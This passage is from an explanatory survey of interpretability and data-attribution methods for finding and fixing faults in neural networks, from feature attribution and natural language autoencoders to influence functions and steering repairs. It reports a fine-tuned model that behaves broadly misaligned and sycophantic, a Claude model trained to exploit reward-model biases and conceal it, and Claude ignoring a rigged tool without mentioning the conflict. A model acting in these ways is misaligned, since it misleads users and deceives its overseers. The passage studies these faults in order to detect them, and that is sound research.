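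The dot product a·dᵢ measures how far the activation extends along the feature. (Dupre la Tour and Mossing use this in place of the SAE's own strength fᵢ, to keep the mathematics simple.) Mean ablation replaces it with ā·dᵢ, the feature's usual level, and leaves the rest of a alone. Setting it to zero would be simpler, but zero may be an unusual value that the later layers rarely meet. The exact effect of the ablation is

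ΔLᵢ = L(with a·dᵢ replaced by ā·dᵢ) − L(unchanged)

A large positive value means that the completion becomes less likely without the feature, so the feature was helping to produce it.

The shortcut is to treat L as a straight line near the current activation, which is a first-order Taylor expansion. A small step of size s along dᵢ then changes L by about (g·dᵢ)s. Mean ablation is a step of size ā·dᵢ − a·dᵢ, or −(a − ā)·dᵢ. Putting this in place of s gives

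ΔLᵢ ≈ −(g·dᵢ)((a − ā)·dᵢ)

The vectors g, a and ā are the same for every feature. One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give g and a, and each feature then requires only two dot products.

Suppose a layer has two activations, with a = (3, 2), ā = (1, 1) and g = (−0.1, −0.3). For a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8), the activation is (2 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.8) = 2.0 above its usual level, and g·dᵢ is −0.06 − 0.24 = −0.3. The estimate is −(−0.3)(2.0) = 0.6, so ablating this feature would multiply the completion's probability by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. A second feature, with direction (0.8, −0.6), is 1.0 above its usual level and has g·dᵢ = 0.1, so its estimate is −0.1, which means it slightly lowered the completion's probability.

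A feature gets a high score only if both factors are large. The gradient alone would give high scores to features that could produce the completion, including those that were at their usual level and so contributed nothing unusual. For this reason, Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend computing the scores on text the model wrote itself.

The straight line is a bad approximation when the function has saturated. Let s now stand for a·dᵢ, and suppose the completion's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. At s = 6 the probability is 0.998. If the usual level is 0, mean ablation would cut the probability to 0.5 and raise the loss by 0.69. But the curve is almost flat at s = 6, where the gradient of the loss is only −0.0025, so the formula gives an increase of 0.0025 × 6 = 0.015. This is nearly 50 times too small, and the feature would probably be left off the shortlist.

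Plain gradients on pixels fail because of the same problem. Integrated gradients can again reduce it, but they take more computation. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used the plain formula.

### One feature behind two faults

Many features help produce any answer, including those for ordinary things like grammar and topic. To cancel these out, Dupre la Tour and Mossing sampled pairs of completions of the same prompt, and subtracted each feature's score for the one without the fault from its score for the one with it. They averaged the differences over the words of the prompt and over many pairs, and took the 100 features with the highest averages.

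They first applied this to a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and, as with the car advice, also misbehaved more broadly. From 35 pairs of completions, they got a list of features closely associated with words such as "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "satan". They used 148 pairs for the second model, which sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

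In both studies, they compared the attribution list with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the faulty model and a sound one. They steered with every feature on both lists and had GPT-5 grade the results. The attribution list contained more features that could push a sound model towards the fault or pull the faulty model away from it, and its average effect was larger. This is fairly good evidence that the attribution formula selects for causes, because the steering test doesn't depend on the formula. The test can't show what the formula missed, since nobody steered with the other two million features.

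The same feature ranked first on both attribution lists. Of all the features on the two lists, it also steered a sound model most strongly towards each fault, increasing misaligned behaviour by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. The passages that activate it most are long political arguments, and the text the model writes under its influence is aggressive and often violent.

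A single direction that drives both broad misbehaviour and flattery would be convenient to monitor. But the two percentages come from steering a sound model towards the fault, so they measure the effect of amplifying the feature, not how much it contributed to the original fault. Steering the faulty model away from the fault is closer to an ablation and gives better evidence of that contribution.

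The method also needs prompts that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly, because an error that the model makes every time provides no pairs of good and bad responses.

### Why 9.11 looks bigger than 9.8

Some language models answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. This error is useful for studying diagnosis because the right answer is clear and two groups have traced the error to quite different parts of the same model.

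The earlier study, *Monitor* (2024), examined individual neurons, the single units of a layer, using automatically written descriptions of the texts that activate each one. It was written by Meng, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for inspecting AI systems. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the question about 9.8 and 9.11 activated neurons whose descriptions mentioned Bible verses and the September 11 attacks. On a test of 1,280 comparisons, the model got 55% right, not much better than chance. After the team set 500 Bible-related neurons to zero, it got 76% right. Zeroing randomly chosen neurons left its accuracy between 54% and 57%.

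The Transluce team considered that the model may have treated the numbers as Bible verses, which would put them in the wrong order because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. It may also have treated them as dates, since September 11 comes after September 8. The experiment can't easily separate these explanations. Neurons also often respond to several unrelated things, so these 500 might do something with numbers that their descriptions leave out, and the experiment can't easily rule that out either.

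The random neurons show that zeroing arbitrary neurons is not enough. But they are a weak control in one respect, because many of them may already have been nearly inactive on these questions. Zeroing equally active neurons with other descriptions would be a stricter test. About a quarter of the answers were still wrong after the intervention, so the Bible neurons were at most part of the problem.

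Sandoval (2025) reports in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* that the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B always got the question wrong when "Q:" and "A:" introduced the question and answer, and always got it right in a plainer layout. Sandoval used activation patching to look for the difference inside the model, saving activations from a run that works and inserting them into one that fails. Copying a whole layer produced gibberish. Copying only the output of the attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to the current one, corrected the answer at layer 10 but not at layers 9 or 11. Copying in the other direction made the working layout fail.

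Layer 10 has 32 attention heads. Sandoval reports that any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads were enough for the repair, that seven were not, and that the odd-numbered heads never helped. This would be remarkable, because head numbers are only labels and nothing in training obviously favours even ones.

There are good reasons to doubt it. The main results rest on 1,000 repetitions, but the model was set to choose the most probable word every time, so the repetitions add little evidence beyond the first run. One chart shows each even-numbered head succeeding completely on its own, which contradicts the claim that seven are too few. The main text describes the "Q:" and "A:" layout as the one that fails, but an appendix presents it as the one that works. Another appendix lists error rates such as 95% for other models, which ten runs per model cannot produce.

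The repair also barely generalised. Of five pairs of numbers, only two produced the error. The repair worked for 9.8 and 9.11 but failed for 10.9 and 10.11.

The other three pairs are limited evidence against the Bible explanation. The model correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12, 7.85 with 7.9, and 3.4 with 3.25 in both layouts, but it should have got all of these wrong if it were reading decimals as chapter and verse. Perhaps 9.11 is special because of the date, or perhaps the layout matters more than the numbers do. The two accounts might also describe successive steps of one process, in which attention heads bring in information that the Bible neurons then act on. Researchers could test this by patching the heads and checking whether the neurons become less active. For now, the Transluce result is the more reliable of the two because it covers far more comparisons, though it is stronger evidence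 that those neurons matter than it is for any explanation of why.

### Turning activations into sentences

In all this work, someone has to interpret a list of features or neurons from short and sometimes misleading labels. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a method that produces sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a single activation vector h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and has to turn it back into a vector ĥ. Together they form a natural language autoencoder (NLA), and training aims to reduce the average of

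‖h − ĥ‖²

the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression on pairs of descriptions and activations. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest error more likely.

NLAs are appealing because they can be trained without anyone knowing what an activation means. For the same reason, nothing in the formula requires z to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some NLAs began producing garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The team therefore begins with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would represent internally at the end of each one, and both halves of the NLA train on those guesses. After the warm start, the reconstructions explain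 about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, where 0% is no better than always predicting the average activation and 100% is perfect. Further training raises this to between 60% and 80%.

There is some evidence that the descriptions reflect what the model is doing. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet about a carrot, the NLA's description of an activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match. They then converted the original and edited descriptions into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. In about half of the attempts, the model changed its rhyme to match the edit.

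Anthropic also tested whether NLAs help to find a hidden fault. It used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented academic paper, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An automated investigator then had to find the common motive behind the odd behaviour. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% with other tools, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). SAEs revealed features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the motive.

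That is a clear improvement, although the investigator still failed in more than five out of six attempts. The conditions were also favourable. The team read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs that read a later layer mentioned individual habits but never the motive, and an engineer with an unfamiliar fault would not know which layer to choose. The NLA had also started as a copy of the faulty model, so its own weights contained knowledge of the invented paper, and some of what it wrote may have come from there rather than from the activation. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, after finding that the old rules undervalued it.

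### Accurate reconstructions from false descriptions

NLAs often invent details. The description of the carrot couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme of a text were more often true than claims about names or quotations. For instance, the description of a text about Korean historical records named a specific source that the text never mentions. An engineer can catch such errors by reading the text, but has no similar check for claims about the model's reasoning, which are usually the ones the engineer needs.

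In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the training signal cannot solve this. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that the description is accurate. Similarly, a note with a car's number plate on it is enough to find the car in a register, even if the note gets the colour and make wrong.

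*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that NLAs with different warm starts reconstruct activations about equally well even when their explanations differ in plausibility. In that experiment, on a small Qwen model, one NLA trained first on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. It explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an NLA with a normal warm start. Only 0.7% of its claims about the text were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA, which is also low. Claude had tended to quote the last word of each text correctly while inventing the rest, and a few true words like these may be enough for most of the reconstruction.

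Lek and colleagues checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. The descriptions still carried a lot of information about the text, since another language model that read only them could pick out the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. When the team trained three NLAs of their own, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate in Anthropic's models, so the increase may depend on the model or on how false claims are counted.

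Training can fail to reward a true statement. Suppose an activation, scaled to length 1, is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" is true and rules out half the possibilities. But the average of east and west is zero, just like the average of all four, so the reconstructor can't make a better guess and the expected error stays at 2. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up. If the noisy copy could have come from either north or east, "east or west" shows that it came from east, so the description is rewarded. On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while slowing the growth of false claims. But it still rewards predicting the activation, so it can also reward a false statement that helps with that.

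To reduce the false claims, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final phase of training in which a language model compared the claims with the text and rewarded the true ones. This improved accuracy substantially. When they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which helped avoid errors but left the descriptions of little use.

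One of Bazzani and Mossing's tests comes close to what an engineer needs. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, then a final question with the square beside a wrong one. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again, which showed whether the square had caused the mistake. They then asked a language model to identify the cause from the NLA's description alone. The language model's performance stopped improving after the first fifth of the NLA's training, and none of their changes to the method helped much. They suspect that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

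Karvonen and colleagues found that tools that read activations did not improve their predictor, and they saw the same gap in the descriptions. When an edit to the prompt changed a model's behaviour, the NLA's output almost always mentioned both the subject of the edit and the behaviour, but it stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. The tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had planted the fault with narrow training. Faults planted this way may leave clearer traces than faults that arise naturally.

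Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading NLA output for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring words, and then checking those claims by other means. They did this when Claude Opus 4.6 disregarded the result of a code tool that a user had asked it to use on an arithmetic problem. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool. The team checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how SAE features contribute to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model processed the question, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that the tool's result had activated. In another case, where a model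 answered English questions in Russian, the descriptions led the team to look for the cause in the model's training data.

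## Tracing a fault to training data and rewards

A model learns the features behind a wrong answer during training, so the original cause often lies in the training examples or the rewards. Rewards are scores that steer training when a model learns from its own outputs. The pneumonia network, for example, learned to respond to the hospital because of a pattern in the pooled data. An engineer could suppress that response, but the next network trained on the same data would probably learn it again.

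Researchers can test a suspect training example by removing it, retraining the model and checking whether the fault disappears. Retraining separately for each of a million examples would take too much computation, so they try to estimate the result.

### The effect of one training example

An influence function estimates how the loss on one test case would change if one training example counted slightly more. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) uses the version that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang derived in 2017.

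Let θ be the trained weights, n the number of training examples, and L(z; θ) the loss on an example z. If training has reached a minimum of the average loss, the average gradient there is zero:

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇L(zᵢ; θ) = 0

Now give one training example z′ a small extra weight ε. Its gradient counts for more, so the total is no longer zero, and the weights have to shift by some small amount Δ to restore the balance. A shift of Δ changes the average gradient by about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The new balance is

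HΔ + ε∇L(z′; θ) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z′; θ)

Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the test case z gives the change in its loss:

change in L(z; θ) ≈ −ε ∇L(z; θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z′; θ)

The influence score is this expression without the −ε. Each example starts with a weight of 1/n, so removing z′ means setting ε to −1/n, which changes the test loss by the score divided by n. The score is positive if z′ was helping with the test case and negative if it was hurting.

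Suppose a model predicts that every patient will stay in hospital for θ days, with a loss of ½(θ − y)² when the true stay is y. Its 100 training records average 3 days, so θ = 3. One record lists a stay of 13 days, perhaps because of a typing error. For a new patient who stays 2 days, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is 3 − 2 = 1. The gradient of the 13-day record is 3 − 13 = −10, and H is 1, so the influence score is −10. Removing the record should therefore change the loss by −10/100 = −0.1. Retraining without it gives θ = 2.899 and a loss of 0.404, a change of −0.096, which is close to the estimate.

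H⁻¹ is the hardest part to compute. H has a row and a column for every weight, so for the pneumonia network, which has seven million weights, it would have about 49 trillion entries. Wang and colleagues therefore use only some of the layers and approximate H⁻¹ with 100 directions, which a computer can find without constructing H.

Deep networks also violate the assumptions behind the formula. Engineers often stop training before it reaches a minimum, as the pneumonia team did. The loss has many minima, and a small change in the data can lead training to a different one. In directions where the loss is almost flat, H is close to zero, so inverting it turns small errors into large ones. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that the usual approximations have often matched real retraining poorly.

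### Checking the estimates against retraining

The standard check on influence scores is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers train new models on many random subsets of the training data and record each model's output on a test case. They then predict those outputs by adding up the influence scores of the examples in each subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded outputs, so 1 means the predictions put the subsets in exactly the right order and 0 means they did no better than chance.

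*MAGIC* (2025), by Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, introduced the most accurate method so far. The method differentiates the output through every step of the training run, so it doesn't need to assume that training ended at a minimum. Chen and colleagues tested it on a language model with 92 million weights, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from simple stories. It scored 0.995 when they removed a random 1% of the passages. On a small image classifier, it scored 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed.

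This accuracy requires a computation about as long as the training run for each output explained. Chen and colleagues' faster method shares 50 of these computations among 500 outputs, but it scored only 0.39 on the language model.

The researchers had also fixed every random choice in training, so that the missing data was the only difference between runs. Normally, retraining on the same data gives a somewhat different model each time. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compared this random variation with the variation from changing the training subset. For a typical test image, the random variance was 3.43 times the variance due to the data. For two language models, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39.

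If λ is this ratio and researchers average R retrainings for each subset, the noise divides the measured correlation by √(1 + λ/R). With λ = 3.43 and the common choice of R = 5, even a method that predicted the average retrained model perfectly would score about 0.77, so low scores are partly due to noise in the test. Similarly, if an engineer removes some suspect images, retrains once and finds that an error has gone, it might have gone even if the images had stayed in.

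Attribution methods are harder to test on large language models because each retraining takes so much compute. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, got around this by fine-tuning a model with four billion weights on documents they had written about invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. The model could have learned these facts only from those documents. They then checked how many of the responsible documents each method ranked at the top.

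TRAK, a fast approximation to influence functions, found about 90% of them when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50. EK-FAC, a more careful approximation of H, fell from 70% to 45%. When the team added documents that resembled the test questions but described other functions, TRAK found almost nothing. BM25, a search-engine formula from the 1990s that matches words, did well throughout. The invented names made matching easy, but the comparison still reflects badly on methods that use the model's gradients.

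Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to saturation, which also causes problems for gradients on pixels and features. If a model gives the correct next word a probability p, the gradient of the usual loss contains a factor of 1 − p, so a word predicted with 99% confidence has its gradient cut to a hundredth, even if that word states the fact. Averaging over the whole document then dilutes what is left. The team switched to a loss without this factor and kept only the ten highest-scoring words or word fragments in each document. As a result, the share of responsible documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

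They also removed the top-ranked documents from another collection of facts and retrained. A bigger drop in accuracy means the method found more of the documents that mattered. The new loss increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. These are large gains, but tracing a single fact is fairly easy compared with tracing a habit. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on choosing training data, filtering toxic text and tracing facts, and no method was best at all three.

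Scores for single examples have another weakness that better gradients can't fix. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, in which a behaviour appears only if the model has seen group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. Removing any one group doesn't change the behaviour, so a test that removes them one at a time would miss the influence of all four. But removing groups 1 and 2 together eliminates the behaviour. Spurious cues may often work like this, because thousands of examples can teach the same cue.

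Developers can avoid some of this estimation if they plan ahead. *DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to tag its answers with the name of the dataset responsible. The tag only narrows the search to a dataset, and the method doesn't help with a model already trained without tags.

### Grouping errors that have the same cause

A model may make hundreds of errors, and tracing each one to its training data would be slow. Wang and colleagues group the errors first, treating two errors as having the same cause if the same training examples influenced them in the same way.

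Comparing the influence of every training example directly would involve very long lists. Their approximation of H⁻¹ has the form MΛ⁻¹Mᵀ, where M holds the 100 directions and Λ the curvature along each. This lets them summarise any example z in 100 numbers:

μ(z) = Λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ ∇L(z; θ)

The influence of z′ on z is then approximately the dot product of μ(z′) and μ(z), so test cases with similar summaries have similar influences. A standard clustering algorithm groups the test cases. For each group with many errors, the team looks up its "opponents", the training examples that did the most harm to the group as a whole.

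On AG News, a set of news stories in four categories, a language model misclassified 475 of 7,600 test stories. Well over 400 of these errors fell into nine groups. One group contained 45 business stories, all of which the model had labelled as world news, perhaps because they mentioned countries. Another consisted mostly of stories about companies such as Google and Intel, which the model had labelled as business but which were labelled science and technology in the dataset. The fault in this group may lie with the dataset's labels rather than the model.

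For an image classifier, one group contained errors on both vine snakes and analogue clocks, which few people would have thought to put together. The opponents that the team examined all contained a clock hand, which looks a bit like a thin snake.

The team also returned to the hand X-rays from Adebayo's earlier study, where attribution maps had failed to reveal a blurred background. They added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image from the mid-puberty class and left the test images alone. For all three cues, the worst group consisted of mid-puberty test images, and about 80% of its opponents were training images with the cue. This is an advantage over heat maps of the same test images. But every mid-puberty training image had the cue, so the list alone can't separate the cue from the class. Still, it is odd for images to harm predictions for their own class, and that might lead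 an engineer to look at them and notice the blur.

The method relies on errors, so it would miss the cue if the test images contained it too. It found 91% of the weaknesses planted in a benchmark, compared with 85% for the next best method, but its false discovery rate was also higher, at 15% compared with 7%.

### Replies in the wrong language

Three recent investigations of language models did not use influence scores. The first concerned early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one example from the system card, a report that Anthropic published with the model, someone drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room sent a distressed message in English, and the model answered in Russian.

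Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the word "vodka" with "champagne" and still got a reply in Russian, which suggests that "vodka" was not the cause. Their natural language autoencoder turns activations into written descriptions, and these mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. One described the message as broken English, probably translated from Russian. An SAE feature for Russia also became active at the same point. In five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the reply's language long before the reply began and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

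The researchers guessed that some of the fine-tuning data consisted of non-English conversations in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for signs of the user's "real" language. They later found data like this. The match is good circumstantial evidence, but only retraining without those pairs would show how much of the language switching they caused.

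### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that began with a reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal habits. One researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked that the check include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

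With GPT-5.4 the creatures became much more common, so the company broke down its traffic by the personality users had chosen. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions called for playful language, which explains some of the difference but not why goblins were becoming more common with each model.

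OpenAI next looked at answers produced during reinforcement learning. Its coding agent, Codex, compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with these words higher. Those answers may also have been more playful in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the reward favoured the words themselves. Either way, training with this reward makes the words more common.

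The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without them. OpenAI's explanation is that a rewarded habit can spread to other contexts, and that developers then reinforce it by reusing the model's outputs as fine-tuning examples. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 because OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause.

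An influence function would have been awkward to use here. It could have identified the fine-tuning examples that mentioned goblins, but the fault had produced those examples, and the reward that caused the fault isn't a training example.

### A stock phrase in mathematics answers

The third investigation started from the data. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Jiang, Sun and colleagues looked for accidental patterns in the examples that had turned Llama-3.1-8B into a chat model called Tulu-3. They ran 10,000 prompts and replies through a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which of its SAE features were active in each text. They used these features as labels for the text, with tens of thousands to choose from, and got no direct information about Tulu-3's activations.

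They then searched for pairs of features that occurred together more often than chance. For features i and j, they measured

log[p(i, j) / (p(i)p(j))] / −log p(i, j)

where p is the share of texts in which a feature, or both features, appear. The result is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always appear together. If each feature is in 10% of the texts, chance would put both in 1%. If both are actually in 8%, the result is 0.82. The team ignored pairs with similar meanings, such as "dog" and "pet", because those are no surprise.

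In one strange pair, features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts tended to appear with a feature for "hope" in the replies. The researchers read the examples and found replies to mathematics problems that included "I hope it is correct". A language model they had asked to look for correlations in the data did not find this one.

New prompts showed that Tulu-3 had learned the habit. It tended to use the phrase when a problem had several parts and featured a character, and sometimes also used it for programming problems. Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B never used it, which is good evidence that the habit came from Tulu-3's training. It came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the training examples. Tulu-3's developers may or may not have wanted their model to pick it up.

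### When to look inside the model

The three investigations needed different kinds of access:

| Fault | What the investigators used | Useful clue | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | Activations and fine-tuning data | Early signs of the reply's language | Translated prompts with untranslated replies |
| Goblins | User traffic, training outputs and rewards | Word counts for each personality | A reward for a playful style |
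| "I hope it is correct" | Fine-tuning data and a separate model | Mathematics in prompts, "hope" in replies | A formatting instruction |

Finding the goblins didn't require activations, because the symptom was a word that a computer could count. A simple search for English prompts with replies in another language might also have found the faulty pairs behind the language switching. But the activations gave a reason to suspect translated prompts in particular, at a time when "vodka" looked like a plausible explanation.

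Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a more direct comparison from Anthropic's test with an automated investigator and the invented paper about reward models. Investigators that could search only the pretraining data, where the paper was, often found it almost immediately with the query "reward model", and descriptions of activations gave them no extra help. The descriptions did help investigators that had all the training data. Those investigators did worse than the first group because they expected the cause to be in the later stages of training and mostly searched there.

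Internal inspection therefore seems most useful when an engineer doesn't know what to search for, or is likely to search in the wrong place. It is much slower than counting words. The autoencoder generates about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation, so reading every position in a conversation of more than about ten thousand tokens is impractical. But an engineer working with someone else's open model often has the weights and not the training data, in which case the activations may be the best remaining evidence of what the data contained.

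## Repairing a fault once it has been located

Once an engineer has traced a wrong answer to a spurious cue, an internal feature or a batch of training examples, they can usually see what repair to try. But even when the diagnosis is right, the repair can fail, and it can make correct answers wrong. Several teams measured both effects in 2026 and found that repairs made inside the model mostly did badly.

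### Where to intervene

An engineer can repair a fault by changing the training data and retraining the model. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) applies this method to a network that detected tennis rackets partly by the people holding them. The network found 86.6% of the rackets in photos with people but only 41.2% in photos without. Hiding the people changed the network's answer 63% of the time, which is direct evidence that it relied on them.

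SPIRE edits photos to break the link between rackets and people. In an example with 200 photos, 90 show both a racket and a person, 90 show neither, 10 show only a racket, and 10 show only a person. SPIRE adds edited copies until there are 90 of each kind, so a person in the photo is no longer a clue that it contains a racket. The grey box that covers a removed object could become a new clue, so SPIRE puts boxes in equal numbers of photos with and without rackets.

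Retraining a large model is expensive, so an engineer may prefer to edit the weights directly. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a table of weights W, and for one input k it produces Wk when the right output is v. The smallest edit that corrects this is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

which gives W′k = v. But the output for any other input x also moves, by (v − Wk) × kᵀx / (kᵀk). That is zero only if x has no overlap with k, so most edits have side effects. An engineer therefore needs evidence that these weights cause the fault, and also a test of the other things the model uses them for.

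Steering adds a vector d to a model's activations without changing its weights. This vector often comes from a probe, or from subtracting the average activations on wrong answers from the average on right ones. Adding a large enough vector in any direction will change some answers, so a fair test compares d with a random vector of the same size.

The engineer can also leave the fault in place and work around it by sending risky cases to a person, rejecting impossible answers or rewording the input. This requires the least understanding of the fault, because a detector that predicts errors on new cases is enough, even if nobody knows why they occur.

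### Errors fixed and answers broken

Every repair should report two numbers. The fix rate F is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the break rate B is the share of right answers that become wrong. If a share e of the answers was wrong before, the new error rate is

e(1 − F) + (1 − e)B

Suppose 50 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong, and a repair fixes 80% of the wrong answers but breaks 5% of the correct ones. It fixes 40 answers and breaks about 48, so the model is slightly worse than before. When a fault is rarer, a repair needs a lower break rate to improve the model.

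A change in accuracy doesn't show how many answers a repair corrected and how many it broke. The 21-point gain from switching off Llama's "Bible verse" neurons could mean that the repair corrected 21 answers in every 100 and broke none, or that it corrected 35 and broke 14. Engineers also need to know which answers broke, so that they can add those cases to their regression tests.

### Emergencies that a model missed

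*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests four ways of correcting a model from the inside. It uses 400 short clinical cases, and physicians judged that 144 of them contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or a risk of suicide. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, caught 65 of the hazards, or 45%. A probe on its activations, however, separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. The paper concludes that the model has near-perfect knowledge of the hazards but often fails to act on it.

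The gap is probably smaller than it looks from those figures, because an AUC and a share of hazards caught are different measures. On accuracy, the probe scored 96% and the model 70%. The probe may also have done well partly by detecting who wrote each case. Physicians wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the hazards, and the other half were real patient messages, almost all harmless. Guessing "hazard" for every physician-written case would give an AUC of about 0.83, much as the hospital alone predicted pneumonia in the chest X-rays. A probe on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, already reached 0.964.

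The team then tried to turn missed hazards into caught ones. For concept steering, they used another model, Steerling-8B, which has a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts that users can turn up or down. For SAE steering, they set the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average level on the hazards Qwen had caught. The other two methods are almost the same. Both add the average difference between caught and missed hazards to Qwen's activations, in layer 22 for "activation patching" and in layer 23 for the "truthfulness separator vector".

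| Method | Missed hazards fixed | Caught hazards broken | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept steering | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 fixed, 29 broken |
| SAE feature steering | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 fixed, 0 broken |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | None |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None |
| Truthfulness vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 fixed, 7 broken |
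| Truthfulness vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | None |

Concept steering did no better than changing concepts at random. The result in the table came from setting the hazard concepts to zero, the opposite of what one would expect from their names.

The SAE result is hard to learn from. The team trained the SAE on only 62,662 tokens, and a large number of its features, about 1,455, were active on each token. They also chose features by their association with hazards, whereas OpenAI's attribution study had found that estimated effects were a better guide. Since changing random features had no effect either, the intervention may have been too weak.

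The truthfulness vector did best, although the team ran out of computing time before running its random control at strength 10. At strength 5, a random direction fixed 3 hazard cases and broke 9, while the vector had a net gain of 10, so the direction probably matters. But the team calculated the vector from the same cases they tested it on, which inflates its results. The counts also leave out the 256 harmless cases, so a vector that made the model raise the alarm at everything would look like an excellent repair in this table.

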